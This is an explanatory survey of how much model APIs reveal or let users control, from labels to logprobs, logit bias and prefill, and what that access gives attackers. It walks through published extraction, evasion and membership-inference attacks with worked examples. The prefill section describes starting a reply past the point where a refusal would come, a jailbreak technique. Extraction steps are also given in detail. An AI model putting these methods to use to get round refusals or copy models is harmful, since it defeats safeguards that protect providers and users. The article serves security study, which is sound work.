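# What model APIs return and let users control, as levels of attacker access

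## What a model API accepts and returns, and what each item gives an attacker

Most people who build software on a large language model use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send requests over the internet and receive responses. The company that trained the model keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, on its own servers. Companies also offer classifiers, which sort images, emails or loan applications into categories, through APIs. The provider decides how much detail each response contains and which settings a request can include. Both decisions affect what a hostile customer can do.

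Output granularity is the amount of detail an API returns per query. A classifier's API may return only a hard label, such as "cat", or add a confidence score, such as "cat, 0.83", which is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. The score helps an attacker copy or fool the classifier. A language model computes a score for every word it might write next, so its API can disclose or withhold far more, and it can also accept controls that don't apply to a classifier.

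### From prompt to text

Software in front of the model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation that follows as one line:

$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(p))$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $g(p)$ is the hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that comes out of all the network's layers but the last. The last layer is the matrix $W$, with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives each token a raw score, its logit $z_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the logarithm of a probability is a log-probability, or logprob:

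$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log P_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are one apart, like the logits. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Someone who sees all the logprobs therefore knows all the logits except for a constant added to each of them.

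The server still has to pick a token. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, describe the usual pipeline: divide the logits by a temperature $T$, apply softmax, drop all but the likeliest tokens, rescale the rest to sum to one, and draw at random. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number $k$ of tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$. Temperature, top-p and top-k together make up the sampling controls. Logit bias comes in earlier: the user attaches a number $b_i$ to chosen tokens, and the server adds it to their logits. With temperature and bias both in play, the formula becomes

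$$P_i = \frac{e^{(z_i + b_i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(z_j + b_j)/T}}$$

though some servers scale by temperature before they add the bias. In the three-token example the settings do this:

| Setting | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing else | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
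| Top-p with p = 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit bias of +3 on "maybe" | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |

At a temperature of zero, the server always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. After picking each token, the server appends it to the text and runs the whole calculation again, until the reply is complete.

### What the response reveals

An API that returns only text shows which token was chosen at each position but gives no information about the alternatives. An API at the next level also returns that token's logprob. A top-k API goes further and returns logprobs for the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. Unlike top-k sampling, this does not affect which token is chosen. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference sets the maximum $k$ at 20. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists the same maximum for DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, and five for Alibaba's Qwen.

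Raw logits are the top of this ladder when the API returns them for the complete vocabulary, since anyone can compute logprobs from them. When the API returns only a partial list, logprobs reveal the total probability of the unseen tokens, while raw logits only limit its range. Suppose the API shows only the top two tokens of the example. Their logprobs imply probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245, so "maybe" must have the remaining 0.090. If the API shows the raw logits 2 and 1 instead, the user knows only that the third logit is at most 1, so the probability of "maybe" could be anything from 0 to 0.21. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, worked out this ambiguity in general and measured it on a small model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The top 20 logprobs left 17.6% of the probability on unseen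 tokens, on average. With 20 raw logits, the unseen share could have been anywhere from zero to about 91%.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their answer. They generate these steps token by token, just as they generate the answer. The provider can show the steps, summarize them, encrypt them or leave them out. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens separately from visible output. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, lists a setting on its *Parameters* page for leaving the reasoning out of the response. A trace contains no scores, but it shows an attacker the model's working, which is often the part worth copying.

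### What the request can set

Users mostly adjust sampling controls to make replies more varied or more predictable. An attacker can set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, so that any change in the reply must come from a change in the request. At a higher temperature, the attacker can send the same request many times and estimate a token's probability from how often it appears. In the example, about 820 draws would estimate the probability of "maybe" with a standard error of roughly one percentage point. A token with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in that many draws.

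Logit bias adds a chosen value to a token's logit, which lets an attacker measure scores the API doesn't return. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and describes the extremes as a way to ban a token or force its selection. Suppose an API returns only the winning token under greedy decoding, and that token is "yes". The attacker slowly raises the bias on "maybe", which starts winning once the bias passes 2, so the gap between the two logits is 2. If the API also returns the top token's logprob, −0.41, subtracting 2 gives the logprob of "maybe", −2.41. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes finding this bias by repeated halving, where each extra binary digit of precision takes about one more query. If the API returns several logprobs, the attacker doesn't need to search, because a large bias puts any token in the returned list.

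Such queries can also reveal some information about the common constant, which would be impossible in exact arithmetic. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) exploit the fact that computers round sums, and round large numbers more coarsely than small ones. They compare logits of 30 and 28 with logits of 29.875 and 27.875, which give identical probabilities. In each pair, they add 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the original pair, both sums round to 32, and the first token wins if the server breaks ties in its favour. In the shifted pair, the sums fall just below 32, where representable numbers are twice as closely spaced, so the small excess survives rounding and the second token wins. With queries of this kind, they recover both original logits exactly in at most 52 calls, using only the token choices. The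 proof assumes greedy decoding, stable scores and a known range for the logits. In tests on three open-source serving programs, the method worked on all 128 inputs to a small Qwen model. These conditions are very different from those of a commercial service with noisy hardware, but the result shows that a control meant only for steering can disclose numbers the provider never returns.

Prefill lets the user write the opening of the assistant's reply, which the model then continues. In Anthropic's API, a prefill is a final message in the assistant's role, and requests to models that don't support it return an error. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier Anthropic guide, recommended it for skipping preambles, fixing a format such as JSON and holding a character in role-play. An attacker can use it to start the reply past the point where a refusal would normally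 come. Prompt attacks have long tried to get models to open with a word like "Sure", but with prefill the attacker can write that word directly.

### Access levels and why they don't form a ladder

| Access | What the user sees | What the user sets | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label or text only | The chosen class, or the reply | The input | Examples for training a copy; trial and error |
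| Confidence score | A probability for the class | The input | Whether a small change moved the answer closer to a wrong one |
| Top-k logprobs | Logprobs of the k likeliest tokens | The input | Clues to hidden prompts; part of the distribution |
| Full logprobs | Logprobs of every token | The input | Every logit, up to one constant |
| Full logits | Raw scores of every token | The input | The constant as well |
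| Reasoning trace | The intermediate text | The input | Worked solutions to train on |
| Sampling controls | The reply | Temperature, top-p, top-k | Repeatable replies, or frequencies from many draws |
| Logit bias | The reply | Additions to chosen logits | Logit gaps, by search |
| Prefill | The reply | The opening of the reply | A start past the refusal |

One kind of access is at least as strong as another if its holder can work out everything the other would provide. Some rows can be ranked this way. Twenty logprobs include five, and the full list includes all twenty. Prefill and logprobs can't be ranked, because a user with prefill sees no scores, however many replies they collect, while a user with logprobs can read the scores of a refusal but can't steer the model away from it. The levels therefore form only a partial order, in which many pairs have no stronger member. Liu and colleagues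 tabulated the same two dimensions for commercial APIs, as returned probabilities and decoding control. They listed Anthropic's Claude as having control without probabilities, GPT-4 as having both and GPT-5 as having neither.

Combining features can also give an attacker more access. An API with both prefill and logprobs lets a user write the start of a reply and read the model's scores at that point, which neither feature allows alone. Logit bias is hard to rank by access level because it returns nothing itself, but a user can use it to work out the model's scores over many queries.

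### What attackers want

The value of a row in the table depends on the goal. Five goals recur in the research:

- Model extraction recovers a model's parameters, or a working copy of it, through queries.
- Distillation trains another model on the target's outputs.
- Prompt and data recovery exposes text the provider or its customers meant to keep hidden, such as an application's standing instructions (its system prompt) or passages from the training data.
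- Misclassification, or evasion, finds an input, often one barely altered, that a classifier gets wrong.
- Bypassing refusals, or jailbreaking, gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to withhold.

Attackers can pursue some goals at more than one level of access. *Better Language Model Inversion* reconstructs a hidden prompt from logprobs, while *Just Ask* (2026) targets system prompts using only text input and output. Distillation is the clearest reason not to read the table as a scale of danger. Nie and colleagues trained a small model on grade-school math, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, then measured how much of that gain a student starting from the same base model could recover from it. Training on top-k scores at positions in math prompts recovered 12% of the gain. Full logits recovered 56%, even though the student matched the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly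 by the usual measure. Training on the teacher's step-by-step solutions recovered 96%. I wouldn't expect the exact percentages to hold elsewhere, since this was one small model and one kind of task. The ordering is plausible more widely, though, because the solutions contained the method, while the scores described what the teacher might write next in someone else's text.

### Query budget

An attack's query budget is the number of API calls it needs or is allowed to make. Carlini and colleagues count both tokens, which providers bill for, and queries, which rate limits cap. The budget matters at every access level because removing an API feature often increases the number of queries an attack needs without making the attack impossible. With logit bias and the top five logprobs, their best method needed a quarter of a query per logit. With logit bias but no logprobs, it needed 3.7 queries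 per logit and was somewhat less precise. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's, recovering the logits for a single prompt would take 25,000 queries with logprobs and 370,000 without.

Liu and colleagues define an API as secure at level $b$ if every attacker without inside access needs at least $2^b$ queries, on average, to make it output a protected passage of a given length. At $b = 20$, that is about a million queries. How much protection this gives depends on the price per query and on whether the provider notices the attack.

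### How NIST describes query access

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the March 2025 edition of AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists query access as one of an attacker's basic capabilities, alongside others such as control of the training data or the model. For classifiers and other predictive systems, it defines query access as submitting queries and receiving predictions, "labels or model confidences". It separates these two kinds of output when it discusses evasion. Score-based attacks use confidence scores or logits, while decision-based attacks, which it calls the more restrictive setting, use only the final label. It reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

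For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues come closer to the table above. They write that query access can vary with "the degree of generation control", such as temperature or logit bias, and with "the richness of the returned generation", such as log probabilities. Those are the two dimensions of steering and disclosure. But Vassilev and colleagues define no levels along either one, and their examples don't include prefill or reasoning traces. Their diagram of attacks on generative systems marks prompt extraction, model extraction and jailbreaking all with just "query access". The split between white-box and black-box attacks doesn't supply these levels either, because it sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A customer who sees only text and a customer with 20 logprobs and logit bias can both count as black-box.

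Their list of defences covers the same two dimensions. They write that providers can weaken some attacks by limiting the parameters users can set and the detail of what the model returns, but warn that these limits may also hinder legitimate uses.

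## Amazon and BigML in 2016: copying a classifier from labels or from confidence scores

By 2016, several cloud companies were selling machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the company trained a model on it, and the customer sent new rows to an API for prediction. Google and BigML also let customers charge others to query their models. Amazon didn't, but it kept the trained models on its own servers, so customers had to keep paying for predictions. Both arrangements work only if users can't copy the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that users could copy one, in Amazon's case for 15 cents or less.

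Of the five services they reviewed, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and BigML returned confidence scores along with labels, and only PredictionIO didn't. The scores were precise: BigML gave five decimal places and Amazon 16 significant digits. The researchers attacked only models that they had trained in their own accounts, using ordinary API requests, and they told the affected companies in February 2016. These were their main results on the live services:

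| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Personal income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Waiting for replies took up most of the time. Each reply took about a tenth of a second from Amazon and half a second from BigML.

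### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds an intercept, and squeezes the total into a probability between zero and one. With input $x$, weights $w$ and intercept $\beta$, the score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds, which anyone can calculate from the returned score. The right side is linear in the unknowns. A model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and one intercept, so $d+1$ queries give enough equations to find them all, as long as no equation follows from the others.

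Take a model with weights 1 and −2 and an intercept of 0.5. The attacker sends three inputs:

| Input | Returned score | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | β = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.50 | w₁ + β = 1.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.50 | w₂ + β = −1.50 |

Subtracting the intercept from the other two results gives weights of 1 and −2, which completes the copy.

The inputs can be random, and the attacker can send them in a single batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a model that was expensive to train can take just as few queries to copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for two-class models and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities matched to within a billionth.

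Models with more classes return several scores per query, but the equations are no longer linear. The attacker solves them by numerical optimization, much like ordinary training but with the returned probabilities as targets. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs, and 530 queries brought this to 100%. A neural network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters needed more queries per parameter. With 2,225 queries, the copy reached 98.68% agreement, and with five times as many it reached 99.96%.

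Amazon's service complicated the attack by sorting each numeric feature into bins by default and giving every bin its own weight. The attackers found the edges of the bins by varying one feature at a time until the score jumped. Amazon also accepted requests with features left out and treated the missing values as zero, so the attackers could fill in a single feature and get an equation with only one unknown weight.

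A copy can also reduce the number of queries that other attacks need. Earlier researchers had used about 20,600 queries per face to reconstruct recognizable faces of people in a face-recognition model's training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied that model first, then ran the reconstruction against the copy on their own computer. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in the data this way took about a twentieth as many queries.

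### Using scores to map a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether income is above some threshold, and ends at a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same label and score, so there is no smooth formula to solve. But if each leaf has a different score, the score identifies which leaf the input reached.

Suppose a decision tree for credit scoring returns "good risk, 0.87142" for an applicant with an income of 50, and "good risk, 0.91305" when the attacker changes the income to 100. The new score shows that the applicant has reached a different leaf, so the tree must split on income somewhere between 50 and 100. An attacker who saw only labels would miss this split, because the label is the same in both responses. Repeatedly halving the interval locates the threshold to within 0.001 in about 16 queries. The attacker does this for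 every feature, then moves on to the newly found leaves.

The method can miss splits when leaves share a score. BigML's steak-preference tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and the basic attack's copy agreed with it on 92% of test inputs. But BigML also answered incomplete requests. When the tree needed a missing feature, the service stopped at the question about that feature and returned the score stored there, along with a list of the features it had used. This let the attackers map the tree from the top down, and their new copy agreed on every test input. On a tree with 318 leaves, the top-down attack cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609. Because the weakness lay partly in accepting incomplete requests, hiding the scores would have addressed only part of it.

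### Removing the scores

Without scores, an attacker has to look for where the label changes. In the two-feature example, (0, 0) gets a positive label and (0, 1) a negative one, so the class boundary crosses the segment between the two points. Halving the interval ten times locates the crossing, at (0, 0.25), to within a thousandth. A similar search between (0, 0) and (−1, 0) finds another crossing at (−0.5, 0). At both crossings $w \cdot x + \beta = 0$, which gives $w_1 = 2\beta$ and $w_2 = -4\beta$.

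The attacker now knows the boundary but not the scale of the weights. Weights of 10 and −20 with an intercept of 5 would produce the same labels, so a copy made from labels alone can match every label and still give the wrong probabilities.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published a boundary search for linear classifiers in 2005. For other models, Tramèr and colleagues mainly used adaptive retraining: train a copy on some labelled queries, find the inputs it is least sure about, ask the API to label those, and train again. These are the average query counts in their local tests, with the share of inputs on which the copy agreed:

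| Target | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 (100%) | 827 by retraining (over 99%); 2,050 by boundary search |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 (100%) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (about 99%) |

Without the scores, copying a model took 20 to 100 times as many queries, but models this small were still cheap to copy. At Amazon's price of $0.0001 per prediction, the cost rises from about three cents to $2.60 for the multiclass attack and from 54 cents to about $11 for the neural network attack. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying a neural network from labels would save anyone money over paying for predictions, but they thought such attacks could still appeal to someone trying to get past an intrusion detector. Labels are also enough for evasion and for membership inference,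 which tests whether a record was in the training data.

Tramèr et al. didn't test label-only attacks on decision trees, where they expected retraining to work poorly. Hiding confidence scores may therefore protect decision trees more than other models.

### Rounding the scores

Rounding the scores is a compromise that keeps some of their usefulness. Rounded to two decimals, the example model's scores are 0.62, 0.82 and 0.18. The log-odds become 0.490, 1.516 and −1.516, and the attacker recovers an intercept of 0.49 and weights of 1.03 and −2.01. The copy's boundary crosses the vertical axis at 0.244 instead of 0.25, so the two models disagree only on inputs in a narrow strip.

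Rounding distorts the log-odds more when the model is very confident. An error of $\delta$ in a score $p$ changes the log-odds by roughly $\delta / (p(1-p))$. Rounding to two decimals can be off by 0.005, which shifts the log-odds by about 0.02 at a score of 0.5 but by about 0.5 at a score of 0.99. A score of 0.997 is returned as 1.00, whose log-odds are infinite. An attacker can avoid much of this error by choosing inputs with middling scores, and can average out the rest with extra queries.

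In tests on multiclass logistic regression, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, so BigML's five decimals gave these models no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than retraining on labels. Rounding can also hinder the attack on decision trees, because it makes more leaves look alike. On two of the classification trees, the attack was not weakened until scores were rounded to two decimals, while on the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely hampered it. Rounding did not affect the attack on trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

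An attacker can adapt to rounding, as Hasan and Vassilev (2026) showed in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. They recovered the directions of hidden weights inside small image models by measuring how the output curves. They estimated curvature by comparing outputs at nearby inputs and dividing by the square of the distance between them, so a tiny step greatly magnifies any rounding error. Rounding hurt the attack when the step was fixed, but a better-chosen step brought the average alignment between recovered and true directions back to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. However, the attacker must feed numbers directly into one block of the network and read that block's raw output, which ordinary APIs don't allow.

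### Deeper networks

In 2016, the attackers matched the behaviour of a neural network with one hidden layer, but did not try to recover its exact weights. Later researchers recovered the weights of deeper networks by exploiting the ReLU, a common component that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.

A hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5)$ outputs zero on one side of the line $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5 = 0$ and rises with slope (1, −2) on the other. The network's output therefore has a kink along that line. If an attacker measures the slope just before and just after the kink and subtracts one from the other, the contributions of all the other units cancel, leaving a multiple of (1, −2). The position of the kink gives the intercept, but the attacker must still work out which side is active. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture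 Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 2020 attack extended this idea to networks of any depth by recovering the first layer, removing it mathematically, and treating the next layer as the new first one. Almost all such attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number and width of the layers. Shen and colleagues dropped that assumption for ReLU networks that return raw outputs, by trying successive widths until the recovered weights showed the pattern expected of the right one.

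Researchers have also done this with labels alone, which reveal kinks as bends in the boundary between classes. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports copying a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, but the method's running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a faster method and tests it on an image classifier with nearly a million parameters. Some steps of that test used information from inside the network, according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), by Ito, Miura and Todo. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), by the same three researchers, shows that the polynomial bound can fail when a unit is almost always active, because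 such a unit rarely produces a visible kink and finding one gets exponentially harder with depth.

Ito and colleagues then carried out a complete label-only attack on trained networks without looking inside them. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies agreed with them on more than 98% of random inputs. The smaller networks, with about 13,500 parameters each, took around 5 billion queries, which would cost more than $500,000 at Amazon's 2016 price. The larger ones took about 106 billion queries. Recovering weights this way costs far more than training a good imitation, so for deep networks, hiding the scores protects the weights much better than it protects the behaviour.

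### Why these methods don't carry over to language models

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why the ReLU attacks don't scale to production language models:

- Language models take tokens as input, and an attacker can't nudge a token by a thousandth to measure a slope.
- They use smoother functions than ReLU, which have no kinks.
- They contain parts the attacks couldn't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different tokens.
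- They are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.
- Their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

Precision remained a common objection in late 2026. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) cites the attacks' typical reliance on 64-bit arithmetic as one reason they don't apply to its 16-bit image models. But *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) weakened several of these objections by recovering a complete transformer block, the unit that is repeated dozens of times in a language model. The block included attention and smooth functions, and had up to 1.05 million parameters. The attack worked even when the block ran in 16-bit arithmetic, with output errors below 1%, and took less than half a query per parameter.

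The block was isolated and had random weights. The attackers knew its architecture, chose its input vectors freely and read its full output vector. A language model's API allows none of this. The customer sends tokens, which pass through every block before the API returns text or at most a short list of logprobs. The last layer is the most exposed because only the softmax separates it from those logprobs, and Carlini and colleagues aimed their own attack there.

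## How many queries a score saves over a bare label

In 2016, copying a small classifier took 20 to 100 times as many queries when the API returned only labels instead of scores. Other attackers want the classifier to get a particular image wrong, or want to know whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Scores help with both, but attackers have also found ways to estimate the missing score from labels.

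### Fooling an image classifier

Researchers call the altered input in an evasion attack an adversarial example. Knowing what to alter is difficult because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, and a small random change to them will almost never produce the wrong answer the attacker wants.

Scores show whether a change helped. Suppose an attacker wants a photo of a cat to come back as "dog", and the API gives "dog" a score of 0.0100. The attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise, and the score rises to 0.0103. Subtracting the same pattern lowers it to 0.0097, so the pattern points slightly towards "dog". Averaging many patterns, each weighted by the score it produced, gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

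$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{dog} \mid x + \sigma u_i)\, u_i$$

Here $x$ is the image, the $u_i$ are $n$ noise patterns in mirrored pairs, and $\sigma$ sets their strength. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used 50 noisy copies of the image per estimate, moved the image a small step in the estimated direction, and repeated. Testing every number in the image separately would take 536,406 queries per estimate.

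Their target was Inception v3, a network that sorts photos into 1,000 categories. They picked a wrong category at random for each photo and let no colour value change by more than 0.05 on a scale from zero to one. The last column applies the price they quoted for an image filter from the company Clarifai, $2.40 per thousand queries:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
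|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

An attacker who sees only the top score can't see the score for "dog" on a photo of a cat, so the attack starts from a photo of a dog and gradually moves it towards the cat photo, keeping "dog" as the top label. With labels only, the attack also makes 50 copies of the current image, adds random noise to each, and counts how many the model still labels "dog". If it labels 45 of them "dog", the image is probably further inside the "dog" region than if it labels 30. This count replaces the score, but it takes 50 queries where the score took one. Multiplying 49,624 by 50 gives about 2.5 million, so replacing the score with the count accounts for nearly all of the extra queries.

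Ilyas and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, using only partial scores. The service returned a variable-length list of labels, with confidence scores that weren't probabilities. The researchers altered a photo of skiers until the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, although they had to allow twice as large a change per colour value.

### Finding the direction from labels

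Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a cheaper way to work without scores. Deep inside a class's region, almost every small change leaves the label as it was, so a query reveals very little. At the boundary between two classes, about half of all small changes flip the label. Their attack therefore does its measuring there:

1. Start with any image that the classifier gets wrong, such as the original mixed with heavy noise. Repeatedly halve the interval between it and the original to reach the boundary.
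2. Try small random changes $u_b$ at that point. Record $\phi = +1$ if the answer is wrong, as the attacker wants, and $-1$ if it is right.
3. Average the changes, each multiplied by its $\phi$, to estimate the direction that leads away from the right answer.
4. Take a step in that direction, then search back towards the original for a closer boundary point.

The estimate in the third step is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$$

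where $B$ is the number of changes and $\delta$ their size. Apart from a constant, this is the earlier formula with a plus or minus one in place of the score.

The two-feature classifier from the 2016 attacks, with weights of 1 and −2 and an intercept of 0.5, shows what an attacker loses when labels replace scores. From the boundary point (0, 0.25), the attacker takes a small step in each direction along both axes. Steps right and down give the positive label, while steps left and up give the negative one. Averaging the four step directions, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), gives (0.5, −0.5), which is 18 degrees away from the true direction, (1, −2). With scores, the attacker could measure that the log-odds change twice as fast along the second axis and recover the direction exactly. Labels give only the side of the boundary each step landed on, so the attacker needs many random directions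 to average out the error. Chen and colleagues began with 100 per estimate and used more in later rounds.

They compared their method with Boundary Attack, a 2018 method that tries random steps and discards those that lose the wrong label. The table gives the typical change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, for the median photo in tests on an ImageNet classifier:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, any wrong class | HopSkipJump, chosen wrong class |
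|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 6.4 | 47 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 20,000 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 7.2 |

On smaller, 32-by-32-pixel images, Chen and colleagues needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to make the model output a chosen class with changes about as small as those made by an attacker who can see the whole network. On the larger photos, they couldn't get the changes that small for a chosen class within 25,000 queries.

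A crude method of using labels probably accounted for many of the 2.7 million queries used in 2018. When Chen and colleagues minimized the largest change to any colour value, 20,000 queries reduced it to a median of 0.091 in attacks aimed at a chosen class. The comparison is rough, because the networks were different and 0.091 is still nearly twice the limit of 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues set.

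An attack that needs more queries also takes longer and is easier to notice. Google's vision API allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take 11 minutes and 2.7 million would take 25 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that a provider could also watch for a burst of nearly identical images.

Research on attacks that use only the top label has continued with *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods. One version of its attack uses a substitute model that the attacker can inspect, so it needs less information from the target. When a language model returns only text, an attacker can also prompt it to state its confidence in words and use that to guide the search.

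### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference can reveal something sensitive about a person. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient has the disease.

Scores help because models often give higher confidence scores to records they trained on. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used this difference to infer whether a record was in the target's training data. They trained "shadow models" on similar data, using the same cloud service as the target, so they knew which records had gone into each one. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the scores of members from those of non-members. With suitable data for the shadow models, the attack needed only one query to the target per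 record.

The attack was tested on models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 shopping records. Half of the test records were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's in its default settings. Google's model had overfitted badly, classifying 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 65.6% of new ones.

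Shokri and colleagues also tested whether returning less detail would help, using networks they had trained themselves. The table shows the attack's accuracy:

| What the model returns | Shopping records | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scores | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, rounded to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Top three scores | 92% | 83% |
| Top label and its score | 89% | 82% |
| Top label only | 66% | 73% |
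| All scores, after regularized training | 77% | 66% |

Returning one score instead of 100 barely helped, since the remaining score still showed how confident the model was. Removing that score too helped a lot. Regularization, which penalizes large weights during training so that the model memorizes less, protected the hospital data better than hiding every score did. It also raised the model's accuracy on new shopping records from 66% to 72%, so customers could keep the scores and get better predictions.

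Even with labels only, the attack beat guessing. An overfitted model is right more often about its training records, so an attacker can simply call every correctly classified record a member. On an even mix of members and non-members, this rule has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy on training data} - \text{accuracy on new data}}{2}$$

which comes to 67% for Google's shopping model. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call this the gap attack and treat it as the baseline that any better attack has to beat.

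The attackers beat it by measuring how far each record lies from the nearest class boundary. In the two-feature model, the log-odds are 1.5 at (1, 0) and 0.5 at (0, 0). Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √5, gives distances of 0.67 and 0.22, so distance ranks the points in the same order as the score. In a deep network this relationship is only approximate, but it was close enough for the attack to work. The attackers used HopSkipJump to find the nearest misclassified input to each record, and called the record a member if the distance exceeded a threshold set using a shadow model.

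On images from 100 categories, this attack reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 88.1% using scores and 83.5% for the gap attack. Matching the score-based attack on a similar set of images took about 2,500 queries per record, which cost about 25 cents. For evasion, the first label-only method needed about 230 times as many queries as an attack with full scores. Here the factor was in the thousands because the score-based attack needed so few queries, but 25 cents is still a small price for an attacker interested in one particular person.

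### Why masking the scores failed

Some defenders tried to keep returning scores while removing the information about membership. MemGuard, a 2019 defence, alters the scores but never changes which label comes first, so the prediction stays the same. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it on four sets of records. Their label-only attack added random noise to each record 10,000 times and counted how often the model still gave the right label:

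| Training data | Gap attack | Scores, no defence | Scores, with MemGuard | Labels only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Personal income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

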